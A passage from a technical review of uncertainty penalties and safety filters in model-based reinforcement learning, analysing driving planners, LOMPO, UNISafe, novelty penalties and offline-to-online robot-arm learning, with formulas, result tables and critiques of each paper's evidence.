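Wintel and colleagues examined the 100 most uncertain moments in one evaluation. Of these, 83 involved other road users and the other 17 had no visible cause. The car collided in 7 of the 100 scenes and behaved unsafely in another 9. The variance therefore identifies complicated traffic fairly well, but much of that uncertainty may be aleatoric.

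### Penalties inside larger safety systems

Several other recent planners combine an uncertainty estimate with new safety features. Their overall results are good, but the experiments don't isolate the penalty.

The system in Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, trains an ensemble to predict both the next state and the cost of unsafe events such as collisions. To predict how drivers react to one another, it feeds each round of predictions into the next. It then computes the risk of an action as

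$$f=0.9\,\hat c+0.1\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\hat\sigma$ the uncertainty, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty includes chance as well as disagreement between ensemble members, and it grows with the speed difference between the car and its neighbours. Training keeps the average risk below 0.5.

With these weights, uncertainty has little influence on the risk score. An action with no predicted cost and the maximum uncertainty has a risk of 0.1, far below the limit. Raising a single action's uncertainty from zero to the maximum lowers the highest acceptable predicted cost from 0.56 to 0.44. A planner that exploits a false prediction of zero cost would therefore pass this check easily.

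Uncertainty also affects how far ahead the system looks and how much room it leaves around other cars. The number of prediction steps is

$$m^*=\big\lfloor\operatorname{clip}(m_{\text{base}}-u_2\hat\sigma,\ m_{\min},\ m_{\max})\big\rfloor$$

where "clip" keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. For example, with $m_{\text{base}}=8$ and $u_2=10$, the program looks six steps ahead at an uncertainty of 0.2 and only two steps ahead at 0.6. This limits the build-up of errors, but it may also hide a danger that lies further ahead.

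Hu and colleagues tested the system in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a highway. The car succeeded in 95% of test episodes, compared with 88% for the best competing method. An ablation on the same route measured collisions near the end of training:

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 6.0% |
| Without the adjustable safety margin | 9.5% |
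| Without reasoning about other drivers | 11.0% |
| Without that reasoning or the adjustable horizon | 13.5% |

These figures assume that the paper's increases are percentage points. Shortening the horizon under uncertainty seems to help, since removing it as well as the reasoning about other drivers added 2.5 points. But every version kept the uncertainty term in the risk score. The training and test runs also used the same mixture of traffic, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar scenes. The car learned by driving in the simulator and had about 284 collisions in the process, which rules out training it this way on a road.

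*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. The planner drives on a simulated four-lane highway and combines proposals from a learned policy, its own previous solution and a set of driving rules. It rolls out the proposals in a world model, rejects those whose predicted cost is too high and keeps the best of the rest. When uncertainty is high, a routing network gives more weight to the rules.

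The table shows success rates at half the training traffic density, at about the training density and at one and a half times that density, with 100 trials each.

| Planner | Low density | Training density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined planner | 100.0% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| SafeDreamer (world model with cost limits) | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| DreamerV3 (world model without cost limits) | 90.5% | 83.0% | 65.2% |
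| Driving rules alone | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The combined planner handled dense traffic better than the other learned planners, but the rules it falls back on never crashed when used alone. These rules are the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing formula. The surrounding cars follow the same rules, which may make them easy for a rule-based car to handle. A learned planner might still be worthwhile if it drove faster or more smoothly, but the comparison does not include reward or cost for the rules alone.

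Liu and colleagues describe their uncertainty measure as epistemic, although it measures the spread of the planner's own best plans. They fit these plans with several bell-shaped clusters, $\mathcal N_m$, with weights $\pi_m$, and compute

$$\mathcal U=-\sum_m\pi_m\ln\Big(\sum_j\pi_j\,e^{-D_{KL}(\mathcal N_m\|\mathcal N_j)}\Big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how different two clusters are. A single cluster gives $\mathcal U=0$, while two equally weighted clusters that are far apart give $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If overtaking and staying behind are equally good, the measure is therefore high even when the world model predicts both perfectly. If a false prediction makes all the best plans look alike, the measure is low just when the planner most needs a warning.

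In the ablation, replacing the routing network with fixed, equal weights lowered success from 97.8% to 89.2%, and removing the rules lowered it to 85.4%. But the routing network also responds to the traffic situation, so a fairer test of the uncertainty signal would keep the network and remove only that signal. The ablation appears to use the training density, since its result for the full planner matches the middle column above.

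The penalty in Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, is closer to MOPO's. The paper aims to reduce congestion where a slip road joins a highway by controlling the acceleration of the 15% of vehicles that are automated. Each automated vehicle observes only the traffic around it. The program learns from about a million recorded simulator steps and predicts the traffic with an ensemble of seven networks. During policy training, it subtracts half the ensemble disagreement from the predicted reward and ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds the 95th percentile measured on held-out data.

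Controlling many vehicles together makes unfamiliar situations harder to avoid, because each vehicle's action may be common in the recordings while the combination is new. If five vehicles each have three familiar actions, there are 243 combinations, and the recordings may contain only a few of them. Disagreement about the combined action can reveal that the combination is unfamiliar, which checking each vehicle separately would miss.

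In SUMO, the average travel time was 145.8 seconds without control and 117.0 seconds with the policy trained on penalized world-model rollouts. A policy that learned by trial and error in the simulator reached 107.9 seconds. A policy trained without a world model, but with the same description of the traffic, reached 120.7 seconds. The world model, its rollouts and the penalty together therefore account for at most about four seconds of the improvement, and some of that may come from the different learning algorithm.

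Liu and colleagues found that adding traffic-flow equations to the world model's training lowered travel time by about six seconds. They did not train a version without the uncertainty penalty. The control results cover travel time, waiting time and time lost in traffic, but not collisions, so they can't show whether the penalty made driving safer.

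## Robot arms that work from a fixed data set

Robot arms are cheaper to test than cars because a failed run usually does little damage. Researchers have therefore tried uncertainty penalties on physical arms as well as in simulators. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) adapted MOPO's reward penalty to robots that work from camera images. Their method closed a drawer with a physical arm in 19 of 25 trials, while a similar method without the penalty never succeeded.

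### Penalizing disagreement about camera images

An ensemble of networks that each predict whole images would need a lot of memory and computing time. Rafailov and colleagues' method, LOMPO (latent offline model-based policy optimization), instead compresses each image into a latent state. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and LOMPO measures how much their predictions disagree. The networks share one encoder, since with separate encoders their predictions would differ simply because they encoded images differently. Each step of a training sequence uses one randomly chosen network, so the ensemble takes about as long to train as a single model.

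During a rollout, the program draws the next latent state $s_t$ from one of the networks and computes how likely that state is under each network $\hat T_i$. The uncertainty is the variance of the logarithms of these likelihoods:

$$u=\operatorname{Var}_i\big[\log \hat T_i(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]$$

The variance is 2 if three networks give −1, −1 and −4, but zero if all three give −4, as they might where the outcome is very random. The program subtracts $\lambda u$ from the average predicted reward and trains a policy on an equal mix of recorded and predicted steps. In theory, MOPO's lower bound also holds here if the latent state contains everything that matters for the future and $u$ is never too small. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a heuristic.

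LOMPO was tested on four simulated tasks. The recordings came from a program that learned each task by practising. "Early practice" covers the period before the program reached about half of expert level, and "late practice" covers the period after. Scores in the table are scaled so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Task | Recordings | LOMPO | No penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
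| Walking figure | early practice | 74.9 | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| Walking figure | late practice | 91.7 | 76.3 | 15.6 |
| Walking figure | expert | 75.8 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Claw turning a valve | early practice | 71.8 | 72.4 | 11.7 |
| Claw turning a valve | late practice | 100.4 | 96.2 | 27.6 |
| Claw turning a valve | expert | 99.2 | 90.8 | 25.2 |
| Hand flipping a pen | early practice | 82.8 | 5.2 | 46.7 |
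| Hand flipping a pen | late practice | 94.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| Hand flipping a pen | expert | 96.1 | 0.2 | 45.4 |
| Arm opening a door | late practice | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Arm opening a door | expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The version without a penalty also trains its policy on latent rollouts, so the comparison nearly isolates the penalty's effect. The penalty made little difference on the valve task, but on the pen task the policy succeeded with it and failed without it. Rafailov and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the small differences mean little.

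The penalty could not make up for narrow data. When trained only on expert recordings of the door task, LOMPO scored zero, while a policy that copied the expert's actions scored 97.4. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known problem with world models that learn from narrow expert data.

### Closing a drawer

For the physical test, a Franka Panda arm had to find the handle of an open desk drawer, hook it and push the drawer shut, using one overhead camera. The arm and the drawer started in random positions. The 1,000 recordings came from an earlier project and consisted mostly of exploration unrelated to this task. That project also supplied 200 images labeled "open" or "closed". Rafailov and colleagues trained a classifier on these images and used its output as the reward.

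LOMPO closed the drawer in 76% of 25 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 91%. The version without a penalty and two other unpenalized methods scored 0% and never reached the handle. For zero successes in 25 trials, the interval extends only to about 14%, so luck in the trials can't explain the gap. However, the test covers only one task, and the paper gives no results for repeated training runs.

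In 24 of the 25 trials, LOMPO hooked the handle and pushed the drawer in, but in five of those it stopped too early. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the classifier rated a slightly open drawer as closed. If so, the flaw was in the reward, as it was with the lane reward on Interstate 80.

Another way of staying close to the recordings might also have worked, as expert matching did on the highway, so the result doesn't show that the arm needed an uncertainty estimate. Rafailov and colleagues left out imitation, the obvious candidate, because the recordings contained too little purposeful behaviour to copy.

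### Separating chance from lack of knowledge

LOMPO penalizes uncertainty, whereas UNISafe, a safety filter built by Seo and colleagues, sets a hard limit on it. The filter can supervise any controller, including a person with a joystick.

UNISafe's world model is DreamerV3, which compresses camera images and robot measurements into a latent state. Seo and colleagues trained it on recordings of successes and failures, together with a classifier that recognizes failures such as a fallen block. They then froze the world model and trained an ensemble of five small networks to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in that state.

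When several world models are trained together, the latent code they predict keeps changing. Keeping the ensemble separate avoids this problem. Seo and colleagues also tried the LOMPO approach of using one random network at each step. In a simulation where a car had to stay out of a forbidden zone, the resulting filter kept it safe in 92.5% of runs, compared with 96.7% for the separate ensemble. The drawback of the separate ensemble is that the uncertainty of its small networks may be high in different places from the world model's own uncertainty.

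The uncertainty measure is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u=H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_{k} f_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_{k} H(f_k),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

Here $f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts, $K$ is the number of networks, and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The left term is the spread of all the predictions combined, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The right term is the average spread of the individual predictions, which represents chance, so subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

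If the three models that placed the swerving car at 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 metres each predict a standard deviation of half a metre, their distributions hardly overlap and $u$ is 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three models. If they each predict a standard deviation of two metres, the distributions overlap heavily and $u$ falls to 0.27, although the variance of the three means is still 2.67 square metres. The divergence therefore depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the noise the models predict. This makes the filter less likely to flag noisy but familiar situations, provided that the networks estimate the noise correctly.

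### What the conformal threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the filter's uncertainty limit, $\epsilon$, by conformal prediction. They calibrated on whole recordings because steps within one recording depend on each other. For a simulated block-stacking task, they held back 100 recordings from training. In each recording, they found the level of uncertainty that 95% of the steps stayed below. They sorted these 100 levels and used the 96th smallest as $\epsilon$.

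The resulting guarantee is

$$P\big(\text{at least 95\% of a new run's steps have } u\le\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 95\%$$

It limits only false alarms, and only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings. Once the filter starts replacing actions, the runs may stop resembling the recordings, which would weaken even that limit.

For a physical test with a tower of blocks, Seo and colleagues had only 30 held-back recordings for calibration and lowered both percentages to 90%. That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn. According to the formula in their appendix, a set of 30 has about a 4% chance of producing a threshold that fewer than 80% of familiar runs would meet.

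The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the exact threshold. In a version of the car task whose recordings never entered the forbidden zone, the calibrated filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 did much less harm, cutting recognition of safe states to 85%.

### Uncertain states as failures

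The filter's value function, $V$, is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure:

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell_t+\gamma\min\big\{\ell_t,\ \max_a V(z_{t+1})\big\}$$

$$\ell_t=\min\big\{\ell_z(z_t),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u_t)\big\}$$

Here $\ell_z$ is the failure classifier's output, which is negative for a failure, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin $\ell_t$ is therefore negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds its limit. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the value is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the best available next state.

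Suppose the arm is holding a block and the current margin is 1. Pulling the block left leads to a state with a margin of 0.8, but every way to continue from there passes through a state with a margin of −0.5. Lifting the block leads to a state with a margin of 0.6, which the arm can maintain. The value is −0.5 after pulling left and 0.6 after lifting, so the filter stops the pull even though the next state looks safe. If the value were a sum of rewards, several good steps could make up for the bad one, but taking the minimum margin prevents this.

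Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the value function and a fallback policy on rollouts of up to 20 or 30 steps. The robot did not have to topple anything during this training, though some of the recordings contained failures.

The benefit of the uncertainty limit depended on how many failures the recordings contained. For the simulated car, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert drives, which never entered an unsafe state, with different numbers of random drives. The table shows each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states it classified correctly. Guessing would give 0.50.

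| Random drives added | Filter without uncertainty limit | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random drives, about 9% of the recorded states were unsafe, and the limit no longer made a difference. Recording that many failures is easy in a simulator but expensive or dangerous with many real machines.

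### Plucking a block from a stack

In a larger simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The filter learned from 3,000 recordings and supervised a DreamerV3 controller from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
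| No uncertainty limit | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble spread | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
| UNISafe with density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |
| COMBO-style caution | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |

The filter without an uncertainty limit used the same world model and recordings as UNISafe, so the drop in failures from 30% to 20% is good evidence that the limit itself helps. With 1,000 starts per method, sampling error can't explain the drop, although newly trained filters might give somewhat different results. UNISafe also replaced five times as many actions, but frequent intervention alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The filter in the last row, which uses conservative training without an uncertainty estimate, replaced more than half of the actions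 without lowering the failure rate.

The filter also kept the arm in more familiar states. Seo and colleagues measured the world model's average loss on each run, which is higher when the model reproduces or predicts the run badly. The average loss fell from 60.2 without the uncertainty limit to 43.1 with it.

In Seo and colleagues' table, UNISafe does not have the lowest failure rate or model error in this test, although they write that it does. The version with the plain ensemble spread had fewer failures and a lower model error (39.1), and the versions with the largest predicted variance and the density estimate also had lower errors (41.4 each). The claim is correct only if "UNISafe" means all four versions together, which the paper's row labels would allow. The sentence and the numbers are the same in the first preprint and the Conference on Robot Learning version, and the project page,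 *UNISafe* (2025), repeats the claim.

### Failures against unfinished tasks

The two-point difference in failures between UNISafe and the plain-spread version is within the sampling error. UNISafe left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 28% for the plain-spread version, a difference that exceeds the sampling error. The plain spread is the variance of the networks' mean predictions, which other researchers treat as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Seo and colleagues argue that it also includes random variation, which makes the filter too cautious in familiar but noisy situations.

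Which filter is better depends on how bad a failure is. If a success counts as 1, an unfinished run as 0 and a failure as $-c$, UNISafe scores an average of $0.72-0.20c$ per run and the plain-spread version $0.54-0.18c$. The two are equal at $c=9$, so the more cautious plain-spread version is preferable only if a toppled stack is more than nine times as bad as a success is good. That may be true for a robot handling glass or working near people, but is unlikely to be true for one stacking wooden blocks. UNISafe scores higher than the filter without an uncertainty limit at any positive $c$, because it had more successes and fewer failures.

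But the 8% of unfinished runs was the best case. Seo and colleagues repeated the test with other controllers and with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. Diffusion Policy is a controller that imitates successful demonstrations, and the LOMPO-style controller learned offline with an uncertainty penalty of $\lambda=0.5$. Each cell shows the percentages of successes, failures and unfinished runs.

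| Controller and blocks | No filter | No uncertainty limit | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, standard | 58 / 41 / 1 | 68 / 30 / 1 | 72 / 20 / 8 |
| Diffusion Policy, standard | 52 / 44 / 4 | 42 / 51 / 7 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| LOMPO-style, standard | 36 / 63 / 1 | not tested | 41 / 26 / 33 |
| DreamerV3, varied | 48 / 52 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Diffusion Policy, varied | 17 / 58 / 25 | 18 / 62 / 20 | 38 / 31 / 31 |
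| LOMPO-style, varied | 5 / 95 / 0 | not tested | 41 / 36 / 23 |

UNISafe raised the success rate and lowered the failure rate in all six cases, but up to a third of the runs remained unfinished. The filter without an uncertainty limit made Diffusion Policy fail more often than it did with no filter, so a filter that relies too heavily on its world model can do more harm than good.

The LOMPO-style rows compare a soft penalty with a hard limit. The penalized controller failed in 63% of runs with standard blocks and in 95% with varied ones. Seo and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty is not enough for safety. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they report only one penalty weight and UNISafe adds a failure classifier as well as a limit on uncertainty. Without any penalty, the controller learned nothing useful, which agrees with the drawer experiment. In these tasks, the penalty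 seems to make offline learning possible without making the resulting controller safe.

### Safe actions that a filter has to refuse

Some unnecessary refusals come from the latent state rather than the threshold. If the latent state contains the arm's position but has lost an obstacle's, the filter cannot distinguish a push with the obstacle in the way from the same push with the path clear. It then has to refuse the safe push in order to stop the unsafe one.

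In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) sort recorded steps into cells of similar latent states and actions. They define "overlap" as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step. If 40 of 200 safe steps lie in such cells, the overlap is 20%. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe steps to refuse every unsafe step in the data. A filter that can distinguish between steps within a cell may refuse fewer safe ones, but no filter can separate states that have exactly the same latent code.

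In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to give a filter the information it needs. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This suggests that better information about obstacles can help a robot finish more tasks without loosening the safety limit.

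Mootz and colleagues also used conformal prediction, but they calibrated on held-out unsafe actions, which limits the probability that the filter accepts an unsafe action. UNISafe's calibration limits false alarms instead. The first guarantee is more useful for safety, but it requires recordings of failures like those the robot will meet. UNISafe's uncertainty limit is meant for failures that nobody has recorded.

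### The Jenga test

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a physical Franka arm that played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. The arm had to remove one marked block and place it on top. One camera was beside the tower and another was on the arm's wrist. The training data consisted of 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower.

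In a demonstration, a person steered the arm with a virtual-reality headset and its controllers. The filter let the person tilt and pull the block carefully, but intervened when they moved erratically.

In the measured test, the arm replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter that could intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe (95% confidence interval about 2% to 19%) and in 82% with the filter that had no uncertainty limit (about 69% to 91%), a difference far too large to be chance. Seo and colleagues had set the other filter to be more cautious because it overestimated how safe its actions were. It intervened at a predicted safety value of 0.2 or lower, compared with 0.05 for UNISafe.

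The test measures only failures. Every sequence had ended in a collapse, so a filter that froze the arm at the start would have had a failure rate of zero. The result can't show how many good moves UNISafe would have prevented or how many blocks the arm would have placed on top. The simulated test suggests that this drawback could be considerable. Seo and colleagues also don't say whether the 50 sequences were among the 90 failures in the training data. If they were, the test is weaker evidence of how UNISafe handles failures outside that data.

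The tower had the same layout in every recording, apart from small shifts in the blocks. Seo and colleagues write that the filter can't reliably protect a tower with an entirely different layout, though it can detect that the layout is unfamiliar. For such cases, they added a rule that the arm halts and waits for a person if even the fallback action has an uncertainty above $\epsilon$. The filter kept working when they changed the colour of the marked block, but the arm halted after larger changes to the scene. Halting is reasonable for an arm at a table, but a car at highway speed can't simply stop.

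### Limits of the filter

Seo and colleagues do not claim that UNISafe rules out failure. The filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its view. The conformal guarantee covers only the uncertainty threshold. The value function and fallback policy come from reinforcement learning and can contain errors. The networks also represent the next state with a single bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly when a block might fall either left or right.

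A more basic problem is that a prediction can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found that UNISafe's uncertainty estimate stayed low when a simulated car entered a slippery zone missing from the training data, and the car crashed.

The value function also averages over possible outcomes, so an action that usually goes well but sometimes ends badly can still receive an acceptable value. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for disturbances added to the model's predictions. It uses 200 held-out recordings to calibrate how large these disturbances can be.

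### Familiarity instead of disagreement

A planner can also penalize unfamiliar predictions without an ensemble. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) added such a penalty to DINO-WM, a world model that represents images with features from a large, pretrained vision network. DINO-WM's planner tries many action sequences and selects those whose predicted final state is closest to an image of the goal.

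Jing and Boularias trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the world model. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. The planner minimizes

$$L=L_g+w\sum_i L_r^{z_i}$$

where $L_g$ is the distance from the goal, $L_r^{z_i}$ is the reconstruction error of the predicted state $z_i$, and $w$ is the penalty weight. Suppose one plan ends 1.0 from the goal with a total reconstruction error of 4, and another ends 1.5 from the goal with an error of 1. At $w=0.25$, the costs are 2.0 and 1.75, so the planner chooses the more familiar plan.

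They tested this on three simulated tasks, in which an arm pushed a pile of small particles, pushed a rope or moved a cloth. They deliberately used little training data, only 100 recordings for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. The table shows the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal over five scenes, so lower is better.

| Task | No penalty | $w=0.125$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.375$ | $w=0.5$ |
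|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The penalty helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and weight, which suggests a real benefit, but its size is uncertain because there were only five scenes and the cloth results go up and down as the weight increases. Jing and Boularias also use the best weight for each task in their main result, which shows improvements of 7%, 27% and 42%. With a weight of 0.25 for every task, the improvement for the rope falls to 18%. They suggest that too large a weight outweighs the goal, and they acknowledge that the method discourages the planner from entering new states even when they would be useful.

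The novelty penalty depends only on the predicted state, so it can miss an unfamiliar action that the world model wrongly predicts will lead to an ordinary state. Seo and colleagues found this weakness in their car task, where a density estimate based on the latent state alone detected only 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% for one that also included the action and 95% for their ensemble. But ensemble disagreement can also miss unfamiliar conditions. Khan and Šiljak found that in DINO-WM it can fall when the physics changes. Jing and Boularias did not compare their penalty with an ensemble, so it is unclear which would work better on their tasks.

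## Robot arms that keep learning as they work

The arms in those experiments learned from fixed sets of recordings. An arm that keeps learning can correct its world model as it works. An uncertainty penalty still helps such an arm avoid early errors, but it also discourages the trials that would reduce the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested a penalized planner on a physical arm that kept learning. After 20 practice attempts, the planner did better than an unpenalized baseline on all three tasks. But most of the improvement came from practice, and the penalty was only one of several differences between the two methods.

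### Why caution can prevent learning

Programs that can gather new data usually give uncertain actions a bonus, rather than the penalty used by programs that can't, so that they try those actions and learn from the results. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, explains this approach. Zidan and colleagues describe Plan2Explore, a method that rewards a program for reaching states where its world models disagree, the same signal that other methods penalize.

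Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, studied the conflict in bandit problems, where a program chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average rewards. For each option, the program computes the range

$$\hat\mu\ \pm\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the option appears in the recordings and later trials, $K$ is the number of options, and a smaller $\delta$ makes the range wider. A pessimistic program picks the option whose range has the highest lower end, and an optimistic program picks the one with the highest upper end.

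Suppose an arm can grasp a cup from the side or from the top. With $\delta=0.05$, the ranges might be as follows.

| Grasp | Recorded attempts | Success rate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 100 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Top | 4 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 1.18 |

The pessimistic program keeps using the side grasp and learns nothing more about the top grasp, while the optimistic program tries the top grasp. If the top grasp works 90% of the time, the arm gains about four successes over the next 20 attempts. If it works only 30% of the time, the program returns to the side grasp after about six attempts, having lost two or three successes. With only one attempt left, the optimistic program would still choose the top grasp, although it could no longer use what it learned.

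Sentenac and colleagues conclude that pessimism works better for short deployments and optimism for long ones. Their algorithm shifts gradually from pessimism to optimism and does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point. However, they assume that a bad trial loses only its own reward. A physical arm that breaks its gripper also loses the trials that would have followed, which is a reason to stay cautious for longer.

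The right amount of caution also depends on how much the task has changed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that differ in how strongly they avoid uncertainty. In simulation, the most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic one did best when the physics and the reward changed. A single $\lambda$ fixed before practice can't suit both cases, so the paper proposes keeping a pool of policies and choosing among them as the robot works.

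### Twenty practice attempts on a physical arm

Feng and colleagues used an xArm 7 with a gripper and one camera. In the "reach" task, the arm had to move an object it was holding to a position above a target. In "pick", it had to grasp and lift an object. In "kitchen", which used a second camera, it had to put a pot in a toy sink. They pretrained a separate world model for each task, using 120 recordings for reach, 200 for pick and 216 for kitchen. Many of the recordings came from imitation policies, which succeeded about half the time on reach and pick.

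The arm then practised each task 20 times, and the world model learned from a mixture of old and new data. The planner subtracted $\lambda$ times the spread in five value networks' estimates of future reward, with $\lambda$ set to 1 for the xArm tasks. The reward was at most 1 per step and the discount factor was 0.9, so the discounted total could not exceed 10. A spread of 1 at every point in a five-step plan would lower the plan's score by about 4.7, enough to rule out many plans.

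The baseline was TD-MPC pretrained on the same recordings. TD-MPC is the planner that Feng and colleagues had modified. The table shows success rates after different numbers of practice attempts.

| Task | Practice attempts | TD-MPC baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0 | 50 ± 18% | 72 ± 6% |
| Reach | 10 | 67 ± 12% | 94 ± 6% |
| Reach | 20 | 78 ± 12% | 89 ± 0% |
| Pick | 0 | 0 ± 0% | 0 ± 0% |
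| Pick | 10 | 28 ± 6% | 33 ± 0% |
| Pick | 20 | 28 ± 6% | 50 ± 6% |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 ± 0% | 11 ± 11% |
| Kitchen | 10 | 33 ± 11% | 56 ± 11% |
| Kitchen | 20 | 61 ± 17% | 78 ± 0% |

Each figure averages two training runs. Nearly all the figures are consistent with nine trials per run, so each probably rests on 18 trials, too few to establish a difference on any one task. If so, the full method succeeded in 39 of 54 trials across the three tasks after practice and the baseline in 30, a difference that could still be due to chance.

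The effect of practice is clearer. The full method went from 15 successes in 54 trials before practice to 39 after it, and the baseline went from 9 to 30. Each method gained more than 20 successes, while the final difference between them was nine. The recordings also mattered, since a TD-MPC planner that started without them never succeeded within 20 attempts.

Feng and colleagues do not report collisions or how often the arm entered unfamiliar states. In the reach and pick tasks, they confined the gripper to a 30-centimetre cube as a safeguard, so safety did not depend on the penalty alone.

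### How much of the gain came from the penalty

The full method differs from the baseline in four ways:

- It learns values only from actions that appear in the data, which reduces overestimates for untried actions.
- It uses five value networks instead of two.
- It subtracts the uncertainty penalty during planning.
- It draws half of each training batch from the new attempts, so that a few new trials aren't lost among the recordings.

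Feng and colleagues removed these components one at a time, but only in simulation, using a hopping robot and a four-legged robot in a maze, with two data sets for each. The penalty improved performance both before and during practice, but the paper shows these results only as curves. The researchers did not run this test on a physical or simulated arm, so it is unknown how much of the xArm's improvement came from the penalty.

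The simulated arm results suggest that it may have been small. On four combinations of pushing and picking tasks with different data sets, the full method's average success rate rose from 20% to 74% with practice, while the baseline's rose from 18% to 78%. On the hopping, maze and walking tasks, the full method's final score averaged 93, against 37 for the baseline. Those tasks account for its lead in the paper's overall average.

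The best penalty weight also varied. Some penalty was almost always better than none, but $\lambda=20$ sometimes slowed learning during practice. Feng and colleagues chose 1 for the arm and the walking robot, 3 for the maze and 20 for the hopping robot. They used the same value before and during practice, though they note that the best value can differ between the two stages.

New data reduces the disagreement in states the arm visits, so the penalty there fades by itself. The arm can gradually extend its familiar region by trying actions near the edge, where disagreement is moderate. But if a very different movement would work better, its penalty may stay high because the arm never tries it.

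The paper's best-known result, a rise in success from 22% to 67%, comes from a version of the picking task with two extra objects on the table. It compares the full method before and after 20 practice attempts. The penalty was on throughout, so the increase measures the effect of practice, not the penalty. In other variations, success rose from 22% to 62% when reaching with an extra object in view, from 44% to 78% when reaching with a different object in the gripper, and from 0% to 67% in the kitchen with a distracting teapot. Success stayed at zero when the object to pick up had a new colour and shape. Feng and colleagues suggest that transfer can fail if the initial model never earns any reward.

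In another comparison, exploratory data that a cautious planner would be unlikely to collect improved initial success. With 100 recordings from an imitation policy, the full method never succeeded at reaching before practice. Adding 20 exploratory recordings raised its initial success rate to 72%, but after 20 practice attempts the rate was 89% with or without them. The paper describes these recordings inconsistently, first as practice runs by an earlier learning program and elsewhere as random movements under human control. *WorldSample* (2026) reports a related benefit on physical robots, where data from online practice, including failures and recoveries, helped a world model generalize beyond its demonstrations.

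### What the value networks can't detect

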